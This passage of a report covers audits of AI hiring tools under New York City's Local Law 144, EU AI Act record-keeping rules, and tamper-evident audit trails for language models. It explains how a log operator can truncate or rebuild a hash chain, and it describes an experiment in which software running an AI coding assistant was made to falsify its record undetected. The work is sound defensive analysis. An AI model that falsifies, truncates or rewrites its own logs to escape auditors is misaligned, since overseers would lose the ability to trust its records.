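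The study does not show that the 95 percent of employers without a published audit broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, may never have heard of the law, or may be waiting for an auditor. It may also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Some of these are breaches and others are lawful, but the public cannot tell which applies to a given employer. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

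Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant build a discrimination case, which might cost the employer far more than the city's penalties. Employers with good results may therefore be more likely to publish, and if so, the average of the published audits would make the tools in use across the city look less biased than they are.

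Gerchick and colleagues report that 96 percent of the 386 impact ratios in the earlier study exceeded 0.8, whereas 53 percent of the 116 audits in their own later collection contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Most of the apparent conflict could arise because the first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits. A full audit of one tool has 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations). If every audit had exactly one ratio below 0.8, 96 percent of all ratios would still be above that threshold.

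### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

Outsiders can't distinguish a breach from a lawful absence, so the law depends on the department that enforces it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) identifies it as report 2024-N-6. The auditors concluded that the department had not designed or implemented an effective system.

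*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the most detailed account. They write for DCI, the firm behind the repeated HireVue results. DCI sells Local Law 144 audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. DLA Piper's account gives the same main figures.

The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read policies and tested the controls. The department relied mainly on complaints, so the auditors called the city's 311 helpline, posing as members of the public with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75 percent of the test calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation. Most of the calls were not logged as complaints about hiring tools.

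Because of these failures, the low number of complaints the department received is weak evidence of how many employers were complying. Job seekers would have struggled to complain even if they had known a tool was involved.

The department had reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. In its review, the department had not used its enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help with technical questions.

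The comparison is a persuasive test of the department's reviewing, since both sides looked at the same companies, but it is weaker evidence about employers. The 17 are potential violations, not rulings, and one company may account for several of them, so the figure does not show that 17 of 32 companies broke the law. The 32 also came from lists of companies with bias audits, published by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The sample therefore excludes the employers that had published nothing, which Wright and colleagues could not classify.

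### The city's reply and the position in late 2026

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that the department promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking of them and more use of the technology office's experts. It also agreed to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and to use interviews, system documentation and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. These methods would let it test an employer's statement that a tool falls outside the law, which it cannot do by searching websites.

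The department declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified. It cited limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak because the department had little basis for judging how widespread non-compliance was. Its complaint line lost most test calls, and its review found one problem where other reviewers found 17.

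Sources differ on whether the department may act without a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's auditors found that the law permits proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The law's text supports the auditors at least in part, because it lets the city's lawyers bring a case and does not mention complaints. It does not specify how the department could make an employer reveal what tools it uses.

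*Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a more active department. The department now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner who can issue subpoenas. The commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

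The 2023 rules appear to still be in force. The Washington Legal Foundation's August 2026 paper describes the same duties as before and treats the promised improvements in enforcement as a future possibility. The proposed rules that WilmerHale discusses concern junk fees and chatbots, not hiring tools.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, but it does not require a bias audit. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires notices instead of audits. Courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. An employer defending a tool in either state will have good reason to keep the applicant records that New York's rules do not mention.

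## The records the EU AI Act requires

New York's law prescribes a calculation but few of the records behind it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires more records but does not require anyone to publish an impact ratio. The provider of a high-risk hiring tool must document how it built and tested the tool, and must design the tool to log events automatically. The provider and the employer must each keep the logs they control.

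None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the starting date for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready on time. Until the duties apply, an auditor can use the rules as a criterion only where a company has agreed to follow them early, for example in a contract.

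### Which systems the duties cover

Two annexes determine which systems are high-risk. Annex III lists uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and biometrics. Annex I lists product safety laws, and AI used as a safety component in products covered by those laws can also be high-risk.

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that a tool used in a listed field is not automatically high-risk. A provider may conclude, for example, that its tool performs only a narrow procedural task. It must then document this assessment before launch and register the tool in an EU database. In New York, an employer who decides that the state or city law doesn't cover its tool leaves no public record. An auditor in the EU can at least ask for the written reasons and use the database as a partial list of tools, which will omit those whose providers never considered whether they were high-risk.

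Systems already on the market before the starting date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The law firm Cooley explains that the exemption covers a type and model, not individual copies. A vendor that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without meeting the logging rules. To check the exemption, an auditor has to find out when the first sale took place and whether the design has changed significantly since. The Act doesn't require an exempt vendor to keep the version records that would show this.

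Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030. This provision is in the paragraph on systems already on the market, so a new public-sector system most likely has to comply from the ordinary date. Cooley, however, presents the 2030 date as a longer deadline for public-sector systems in general.

The European Commission may further reduce the duties for products. By August 2027 it must specify where a product law already gives equivalent protection, and it may then limit the AI Act's requirements for those products, including those on documentation and logs.

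### What the technical documentation must contain

The European Commission's *Article 11* page gives the amended rule on technical documentation. The provider must write the documentation before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date and make it clear enough for authorities to assess compliance. Small firms may use a simplified form, and the Omnibus extended this option to somewhat larger firms. The Omnibus did not change the minimum contents, which the Commission's *Annex IV* page lists in nine items. The table groups these items, and its last column is an inference about their use.

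| Required content | What an auditor could do with it |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose, versions, instructions for use | Check whether the deployer uses the system as intended |
| Design choices and assumptions, outside components, and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data | Trace a fault to a decision and ask who made it |
| Test data, metrics, possible discriminatory effects, test logs, and dated and signed test reports | Repeat a test or question the person who signed the report |
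| Accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable harms, human oversight | Compare the stated accuracy with results in use |
| Risk management, changes to the system, standards applied | Check whether the provider reassessed the risks after a change |
| Declaration of conformity, plan for monitoring after launch | Check whether the provider carried out the plan |

Several gaps that auditors found in earlier cases would breach these rules. In the pilot by Benbouzid and colleagues, for example, the auditors had to enter "not known" for the evaluation metrics. The rules also require a description of data cleaning, which would help an auditor who has to rely mainly on what staff say about it, as happened at AstraZeneca.

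But the provider writes the documentation itself and may describe the training data only in general terms. The provider must state how accurate the system is for particular groups, though Annex IV, like New York's law, sets no limit on differences in results between groups.

Annex IV requires all test reports, but a file can look complete when some are missing. For example, a team might run twelve tests and file only the nine reports with good results. An auditor could detect the omission from the test logs if the testing software numbers every run automatically, because three run numbers would have no report.

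Some deployers, including public bodies, must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, which resembles Queensland's FAIRA form. The Omnibus lets them reuse parts of their data protection assessment. An auditor should check that the reused text covers more than privacy.

### Three purposes for automatic logs

The European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out the logging rule, which the Omnibus left unchanged. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and those events must be relevant to three purposes.

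1. Identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, includes the definition: a change after launch that the provider's original assessment did not foresee, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An example would be an employer who starts using a recruitment tool to choose staff for dismissal.
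2. Helping the provider monitor the system after sale. A hiring tool's log might reveal that the share of applicants scoring above 70 fell from 40 to 25 percent in three months.
3. Helping the deployer monitor the system in operation, for instance by showing that it cannot open a certain type of file.

aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, connects these purposes with records that developers often keep anyway. A log of each use helps to find the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour. Identifiers for datasets and training runs let an engineer trace a model back to the data and process that produced it.

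Article 12 lists three purposes for logging, and reconstructing one person's case is not among them. A provider could argue that daily totals are enough to detect a fall in scores, but those totals would not help a rejected applicant. Article 12 also does not require the log to be tamper-evident.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification systems, which identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. These systems must at least be able to log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

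This list would help an auditor investigate a wrongful match, but it has the same weakness as Queensland's camera figures, because the system doesn't have to record inputs that produced no match. The log may therefore contain no evidence of the people the system failed to recognise. The list also includes the names of the people who verified a match but not whether they agreed with it, so an auditor could not tell whether they were approving matches without checking them.

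### Reconstructing a rejected application

Suppose in March 2028 an employer uses a vendor's tool that scores CVs out of 100, with a cut-off of 70. The tool gives three points for each year of relevant experience. A candidate with eight years' experience scores 58, and a recruiter confirms the rejection. The tool had read only the first page of the CV and counted three years. The five missing years were worth 15 points, so the correct score was 73.

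The table lists the fields an auditor would need to discover this.

| Field in the log | What it would show | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Application number, date and time | Which entries belong to this candidate | Not named for hiring tools |
| Version and settings of the tool | Whether the fault arrived with an update | The documentation must describe versions, but the Act does not specify that each log entry must identify one |
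| CV text as the tool read it | The missing second page | Not named |
| Score and the points behind it | 58 points, with three years counted | Not named |
| Errors and warnings | Whether the tool noticed an unread page | Covered if relevant to one of the three purposes |
| Cut-off in force | That a score of 73 would have been enough | Not named |
| Recruiter, material viewed, decision and reason | Whether anyone opened the CV | Not named; only biometric logs must identify reviewers |

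If the log contains only a file name, a time and a score of 58, the auditor will see nothing wrong. The most useful field here is the text the tool extracted from the CV, because the auditor can compare it with the original in a minute.

The fields may also be split between organizations, with the score in the vendor's system and the cut-off and the recruiter's decision in the employer's recruitment software. Joining these records into an audit trail takes a shared application number, which the Act does not require.

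An auditor might also want to run the CV through the tool again, which requires the version that scored it in March. The Act's retention rules cover documents about the system, not a working copy of every old model. The employer's contract with the vendor could require the vendor to keep those copies.

Once the auditor has found the fault, they can use the same log to check how many applicants it affected. If 400 of the employer's 2,000 applicants sent longer CVs, the auditor can check how many of those 400 also lost a page. Older applicants may well have longer CVs, so an ordinary software error could lead to age discrimination.

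*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) makes the stronger claim that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI make decisions together. The paper proposes recording when authority passes between person and system, whether people exercised oversight, how they corrected errors and who was responsible for the final decision. These fields would help in the example, where the recruiter's part is hard to reconstruct.

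The legal argument is less certain because lawmakers expressly required biometric logs to identify human reviewers but didn't require this of hiring tools' logs, which suggests they meant to leave the matter open. The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and a public dispute over an airline's chatbot, so it doesn't show that employers would fill in the extra fields accurately.

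### The two logging standards

Technical standards should settle some of what the Act leaves open. One is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems generally. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises a draft of the standard. Under that draft, routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention would each trigger logging. Entries would include errors, their severity and what the system did next, such as trying again or alerting a person. They would also include times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

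The draft also covers storage and who may read, write or delete logs. It includes a sample data structure but doesn't require a fixed format, so an auditor may have to learn a new format for each vendor. In the hiring example, such a log should record an intervention by the recruiter. It would record the unread page only if the software had detected the error.

The draft European standard prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, follows the Act more closely. It has separate clauses on events that may indicate a risk or a substantial modification, events needed for monitoring after sale, and events that help the deployer. Another clause covers the four items for remote biometric identification. The draft also includes requirements for storage, privacy and regular reassessment of which events to log.

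According to VDE, providers would use risk management to choose which events to log. A provider who did not foresee that its tool might read only half of a CV may therefore not log what it read. An auditor should compare the list of logged events with complaints and incidents since launch, and with the provider's own list of risks.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification, and the European standard builds on it and maps its own clauses to the Act. Once the EU has published a reference to a finished European standard of this kind, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Anyone who disputes this has to show why the standard was not enough.

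Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. Voting on ISO/IEC's draft international standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), had ended in February, and the text had since reached its final draft. By November, the *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards body, referred to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests that the international text was complete. The version for adoption in Europe was still a final draft.

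prEN 18229-1 was further behind. It went to national standards bodies for comment only in May 2026, so it is unlikely to be final by the end of the year. An auditor can use it now as a guide to good practice, but a provider cannot use it to claim the legal presumption.

### Ten years for documents, six months for logs

The Act's retention periods vary widely. For documents, *Article 18*, as reproduced by activemind.legal, requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management records, the declaration of conformity and any decisions by outside assessors for ten years after the system goes on the market.

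Article 19, reproduced on activemind.legal, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, as aai-institute notes. The Omnibus did not change these periods.

If the candidate rejected in March 2028 complains in November, the employer may already have deleted the log. The auditor could still read how the vendor designed the tool, but could no longer see what it did with her CV. Six months is only the minimum retention period, and an auditor could reasonably question whether it is long enough for a hiring tool if applicants have more time than that to bring a claim.

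But keeping every log for ten years would put more people's personal data at risk. An employer with 20,000 applicants a year would hold records on about 10,000 people under a six-month rule and 200,000 under a ten-year rule. Most of them would never dispute a decision, but a data breach could expose all their records. EU data protection law generally allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it, and Article 19 expressly makes its retention period subject to that law.

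A sensible compromise is to keep full applicant records until the deadline for legal claims has passed, keep records of disputed cases longer, and then keep only totals for each group. A later auditor could use the totals to compare groups but not to re-examine an individual score. The employer should set this schedule before launch and record the reasons for it, because deletion that begins just after a complaint looks suspicious even if the schedule allows it.

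The conflict is greater for sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. The Omnibus lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias only where strictly necessary. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and may not give other parties access to it.

Read literally, this last condition could prevent an outside auditor from recalculating an impact ratio by ethnicity from the original records, which is the main task of a New York bias audit. The auditor would have to rely on totals, signed test reports and the organisation's mandatory record of why it needed the data. The organisation could not solve this problem by keeping the data longer, so the quality of the original test report matters a great deal.

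### Who may see the records

The European Commission's *Article 74* page sets out the access rights of market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act. Providers must give them full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data they need for their work. Article 21 also lets authorities request the logs under a provider's control.

Source code is harder to get. An authority must give reasons, the code must be necessary for assessing compliance, and checks based on the data and documents must have failed or proved insufficient. Trying those checks first makes sense in the hiring example, where the fault is visible in the log and the authority would not need the code. But it could delay an investigation into a fault that only the code reveals.

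These rights belong to public authorities. A private auditor hired by an employer has no right under Article 74 to see the vendor's training data, so the problem AstraZeneca had with outside suppliers remains. When a provider builds a high-risk system from another company's model, the Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This requirement does not cover an employer who buys the finished tool.

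Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination bodies, can obtain the records the Act requires through the market surveillance authority. The Omnibus gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for many systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can inspect premises, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. It can also order a company to retain data, which could save logs the company would otherwise soon delete.

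### Self-assessment and assessment by an outside body

Before launch, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers do this themselves for the uses in Annex III other than biometrics, so no outsider has to examine a hiring tool, for example, before employers start using it.

Biometric systems that identify people remotely, sort them into categories or recognise their emotions may need assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national authority. Under Article 43, a provider who has fully applied the relevant European standards may choose self-assessment instead. The delay in the standards therefore affects both who assesses these systems and how they do it.

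AI in products goes through the assessment procedure in the relevant product law. The Omnibus makes clear that adding AI does not by itself require a manufacturer to have an outside body assess the product. If the product law allows self-assessment based on standards, the manufacturer may still use that option if it also applies standards covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

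A self-assessed declaration of conformity is evidence that the provider has accepted responsibility, but it is weak evidence that the system complies, because the provider both wrote and judged the documents. A notified body adds a second judgement, although the provider pays for it. Both assessments happen before launch, so they can't show which cut-off an employer later chose or whether its recruiters read the CVs.

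### capAI's mapping from ethics to law

*capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) offered organisations a procedure for conformity assessment two years before the Act became law. Two of its six authors, Mökander and Floridi, had followed AstraZeneca's audit. The procedure is based on the European Commission's proposal for the Act and aims to turn ethics principles into criteria that an organisation can verify, with legal compliance as the minimum.

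The procedure covers a system's design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement, and it produces three documents. The first is a confidential internal review protocol, which supplies the technical documentation. The second is a summary datasheet for the EU's public database. The third is an optional scorecard that describes the system's purpose, values, data and governance for customers and others.

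The ethics procedure by Floridi and colleagues requires organisations to state openly how they decided between competing aims. Annex IV requires a record of trade-offs in the technical solutions chosen to meet the Act's requirements. If a vendor accepts lower accuracy in return for scores that recruiters can understand, one written record of that decision could serve both purposes. However, none of Annex IV's nine items corresponds to the procedure's retirement stage.

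An auditor can check such a mapping line by line to confirm that the procedure contains a question for every legal requirement, but the mapping doesn't show whether the answers are true. The vendor in the hiring example could have answered every question, including one about whether the tool reads applications correctly, and the tool would still have missed the second page.

The mapping also applies only to the legal text it was based on. capAI's first version dates from March 2022, so an auditor would have to check it again against the 2024 Act and the 2026 amendments.

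Floridi and colleagues describe the protocol's result as an "independent" assessment that lets organisations demonstrate conformity to everyone concerned. This overstates its independence and reach, because the organisation completes the protocol itself and most outsiders would see only a summary.

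## A tamper-evident audit trail for language models, 2026

The EU AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but it doesn't require them to be tamper-evident or to show who approved each change. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose an audit trail with both features for the models behind chatbots and writing assistants. They also released a small open-source Python library that implements part of the design.

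The paper argues that when a language model causes harm, the organisation using it often can't work out which version was running, what data shaped it or who approved its release. This information may exist, but it is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

### From model selection to incident response

The trail covers a model's whole life cycle. The table gives examples of what Ojewale and colleagues want recorded at each stage. If an organisation gets its base model from a provider, its trail starts at the stage in the second row.

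| Stage | Technical events | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Training a base model | Data sources, filtering, training settings, test results | Approval to start training; exceptions for particular data; release |
| Selecting a base model | Name, version, supplier, licence terms | Who chose it, who owns it in production, which uses are excluded |
| Adapting and testing it | Dataset version, training run, prompts, test results | Approval of the dataset; decision that the model is ready, with conditions |
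| Deployment | Version in use, settings, safety filters, share of users | Decision to go live; who may change or withdraw the system |
| Monitoring and incidents | Usage, triggered filters, signs of declining performance | Who assessed an incident, on what evidence, and what they decided |

The design has three types of decision event. An approval authorises a step, such as using a dataset or launching a version. A risk waiver allows a departure from a standard control for a limited time or within a limited scope. An attestation is a person's formal statement, for example that an evaluation was complete. Each event includes the decision's owner, the reasons, any conditions and references to supporting documents.

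The trail records approvals and waivers alongside technical events so that an auditor can check one against the other. Suppose a committee approves version 1.2 of a model on Monday and engineers launch version 1.3 on Tuesday. The committee's minutes and the deployment log each look fine separately, but the mismatch is easy to find if both events are in one trail and carry the same kind of version identifier. Recording waivers also makes it harder to invent excuses later. If a team skipped a test and the trail contains no waiver, an auditor has reason to question a manager who claims to have authorised the exception.

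Organisations can add rules about the order of events. The paper gives the example of a profile for high-risk systems that requires approval before any deployment. A program can check such a rule on every release, so the auditor doesn't have to sample releases.

### The capture, store and use layers

The capture layer consists of "emitters", small pieces of code that attach to software the team already uses. In the library, one emitter records the settings and results of each training run, and another records each request to the finished model. People enter approvals, waivers and attestations through a separate command-line tool, so risk and compliance staff can add them without touching the model's code.

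The store layer adds each event to the end of the trail and links it to the previous one. The library uses a text file with one event per line, though a larger organisation might use a database.

In the use layer, auditors can verify the links, filter the events for one model or deployment, compare two versions and export what they need. The organisation can also log these exports to record who inspected the evidence.

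The design also partly solves the problem AstraZeneca's auditors had with outside suppliers. A supplier that won't share its training data can publish a signed reference to an entry in its own trail, along with a version number and a digital fingerprint of the data. If a regulator later obtains the data, it can use the fingerprint to check whether they are the same data the supplier recorded. The buyer still can't see the data.

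### A complaint about a mortgage

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the design with an invented bank. Its chatbot, BankGPT, answers customers' questions about mortgages, while human loan officers keep the authority to lend. The bank took a supplier's model, trained it further on old customer service transcripts and released it to some of its customers. Months later, a customer follows the chatbot's guidance and learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage doesn't suit the customer's income and risk profile. A loan officer passes on the complaint, and the bank opens a review.

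The investigators start by filtering the trail for the chatbot's deployment identifier. The paper lists the kinds of events they would find, but the dates and details in this table are invented to show what a reconstructed timeline could look like.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | Approval: the model risk committee allows the base model and the transcripts |
| 12 February | Training ends and produces version 1.0 |
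| 16 February | Evaluation: version 1.0 gives suitable advice on 480 of 500 test questions |
| 20 February | Approval: the committee allows version 1.0 for 5 percent of customers, if it asks about income before recommending a mortgage |
| 23 February | Deployment: version 1.0 goes live for 5 percent of customers |
| 4 May | Configuration change: a shorter prompt omits the question about income |
| 11 May | Rollout change: the share of customers rises to 50 percent |
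| 19 May | Request and reply: the customer's conversation |
| 8 June | Incident: the bank opens its review |

The investigators can see that the customer used version 1.0 with the shorter prompt, which broke the committee's condition. The trail contains no approval for either change in May. A rule requiring approval before deployment would not have applied to either, because neither is a deployment event.

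Ojewale and colleagues point out that a trail shows the order of events, not their causes, so the bank would still have to interview staff and analyse other logs. The customer might have received the same advice under the old prompt. The bank could test this by putting the customer's questions to version 1.0 with each prompt, if it kept the questions.

To protect privacy, the library stores a fingerprint of each request and reply instead of the full text, with an optional short preview. A bank that has kept the full conversation elsewhere can use the fingerprints to confirm that nobody edited it, but the fingerprints alone won't reveal what its chatbot told a customer.

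### How a hash chain works

The fingerprints are cryptographic hashes, which are short strings of fixed length computed from data of any length. The library uses SHA-256, whose output is usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but any change to the input gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

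A hash chain uses this property to link events. The hash of each event covers both the event and the previous hash:

h(i) = SHA-256(event i with h(i−1))

The first event has no predecessor, so the library uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. Every later hash depends on all the events before it.

Here is a chain made from three of the bank's events. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

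| Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluation: 480 of 500 answers suitable | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2. Approval: version 1.0 for 5 percent of customers | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3. Deployment: version 1.0 live for 5 percent | a94b | 03d8 |

If someone changes the approval from 5 percent to 50 percent, the auditor who recalculates the hash of event 2 gets, say, e6f2 instead of a94b and knows that the entry has changed. If that person also replaces the stored hash with e6f2, it no longer matches event 3, which still lists a94b as the previous hash.

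Deleting the approval also leaves a break. Event 3 now follows event 1, whose hash is 7c1e, but event 3 still refers to a94b. The auditor can tell that something between the two is missing or altered, but not what it was.

In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a similar chain by modifying, reordering, inserting and deleting events in 2,000 random trials. Verification flagged every change. This result follows from the mathematics, so the trials mainly show that the program has no serious bugs. They covered changes within a sealed log, where the end of the chain is already fixed.

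### What a plain chain misses

Ojewale and colleagues overstate what auditors can confirm by replaying a plain chain like the one in their library. They write that replaying the chain lets auditors confirm that the trail "has not been altered or truncated since it was written".

Truncation means cutting off the end of the log. If someone deletes event 3, the remaining two events still form a valid chain because no later entry refers to the missing hash. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for biological design software, explains that any opening portion of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The bank could delete everything after 3 May, and the trail would look as if no events had occurred since then.

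Whoever controls the file can also rewrite it completely. They can change the approval, recalculate its hash, put the new hash into event 3 and recalculate that event's hash too. The altered chain then passes every check. The method is public, and at the recording speed Nakrani measured, tens of microseconds per event, a computer could rebuild a chain of a million events in less than two minutes.

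A plain chain therefore protects against accidents and against people who can edit an entry but not rebuild the file, such as a careless or poorly informed insider. It gives an auditor little protection against the organisation that runs the log.

### Signatures and outside copies

Ojewale and colleagues suggest strengthening the store layer's protection by adding digital signatures and depositing evidence of the log's state with an outside service.

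A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. If the committee's chair signs each approval with a key that the engineers don't have, the engineers can't forge an approval or change its terms. But signatures alone don't stop truncation, because every remaining entry still has a valid signature. They also don't help if the same administrator holds all the keys, since that person can re-sign rewritten entries.

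An outside copy of the latest hash, often called an anchor, deals with both problems. Suppose the bank emails its auditor the latest hash and the number of entries every Friday. The email of Friday 15 May covers both of the May changes. After the complaint in June, a manager decides to add an approval dated 1 May. To place it before the change of 4 May, the manager has to recalculate every later hash, and the chain no longer matches the auditor's copy. If the manager adds it at the end of the log instead, it fits the chain, but the auditor can see that it wasn't among the entries that existed on 15 May.

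The auditor needs both the hash and the number of entries to find the right point in the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, suggests keeping the outside copy in storage that nobody can overwrite, or in a public log.

Entries added since the last anchor can still be changed without detection. If the bank anchors its log every Friday, it could rewrite Monday's events on Thursday without contradicting anything the auditor holds. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, studied a system that logs decisions about AI agents' actions and found that up to several hundred recent events at a time were not yet covered by a signed checkpoint. More frequent anchors leave fewer entries unprotected and add little data, since a hash is only 32 bytes.

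An organisation could also keep two versions of its log and show one to the regulator and the other to its auditor. Each version could have valid signatures and its own anchors. The regulator and auditor would discover the discrepancy only if they compared the hashes they had received, or if the organisation had to publish a single hash for everyone.

### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

To check a single event against the latest hash of a chain, an auditor has to work through every later link. Crosby and Wallach calculated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that this can take 800 megabytes of data in a log of 80 million events. Their tree-based prototype needed only 3 kilobytes.

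The audit trail uses a Merkle tree, in which a program hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains this with four records, whose hashes are A, B, D and F. Hashing A and B together gives C, and hashing D and F together gives G. Hashing C and G together gives H, the hash at the top of the tree, which depends on all four records.

Suppose an auditor holds H and wants to know whether record 3 is in the log. The log's operator supplies the record and two hashes, F and C. The auditor hashes the record to get D, combines D with F to get G, and combines C with G. If the result is H, the record is in the log. The two hashes are called an inclusion proof, and they let the auditor check the record without seeing the other three.

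Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log doubles about 20 times as it grows from one record to a million, so a proof for a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The bank could use such a proof to show a regulator one customer's record without disclosing anyone else's.

The operator can also prove that it has only added records to the log since an earlier date, such as last Friday. This second kind of proof uses selected hashes from the tree to show that the records under Friday's top hash are still there, unchanged and in the same order. An auditor who kept that hash can check this without downloading the records.

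Web browsers already rely on public logs of this type to detect wrongly issued website certificates. Under the IETF's standard for these logs, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. If the operator can't provide one, that is evidence that the log has not worked correctly.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) applies the same idea to AI decisions. A prototype returns a signed receipt for each decision and later groups the records into signed Merkle trees. If the bank's committee received a receipt for every approval, the bank could not quietly omit a record, because a committee member could produce the receipt and ask for the matching record. Building and signing a tree of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, and checking an inclusion proof took about 4 microseconds, so computing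 time is no reason to do without them.

All these methods depend on somebody checking the log, because, as Crosby and Wallach stress, nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines. A bank that emails its auditor a hash every Friday gains nothing if the auditor never compares the hashes with the log.

### Forward integrity

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a method that needs little computation and keeps an intruder who takes over the logging computer from changing entries recorded before the break-in without detection. This property is called forward integrity.

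The computer uses a secret key to calculate a check value for each entry. It then derives a new key from the old one with a function that nobody can run backwards, and erases the old key. An intruder who breaks in on Thursday finds Thursday's key but can't work out Wednesday's, and so can't forge Wednesday's entries.

The basic method doesn't stop the intruder from deleting the last entries, as *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) notes. Later designs added a combined signature over all the entries, which no longer matches the log if someone shortens it. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents Nitro, a faster system that also defends against truncation.

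Forward integrity assumes that the log's operator is honest until the break-in. This suits a bank that fears hackers but suits an audit poorly, because the operator may have something to hide. A bank that kept a copy of its first key could derive all the later keys and rewrite any entry. An anchor gives auditors more protection because it is kept in their files, which the bank can't alter.

### False entries and missing events

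Signatures, anchors and Merkle trees establish a log's integrity, meaning that its entries haven't changed since they were recorded. The log can still be incomplete or contain false entries.

For example, the library's command-line tool asks the user to enter the owner of each approval. Without a signature, an engineer could enter the name of a committee member who doesn't know about the chatbot, and the chain would preserve the false approval. Requiring the committee member's signature would prevent this, but a member could still sign without reading the evaluation.

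*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a hash chain can verify even when the record it covers is false. The researchers added a hash chain to the record kept by the software that runs an AI coding assistant, then made the software falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. A second record, which the researchers kept outside the software's control, exposed every falsehood. Because the researchers planted the falsehoods themselves, the result doesn't show how often real logs are wrong.

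Omissions are especially hard to find. The bank's emitters record changes that go through the normal deployment software. If an engineer logs in to the server and edits the prompt by hand, the log may not show it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design that anchors its logs on a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal.

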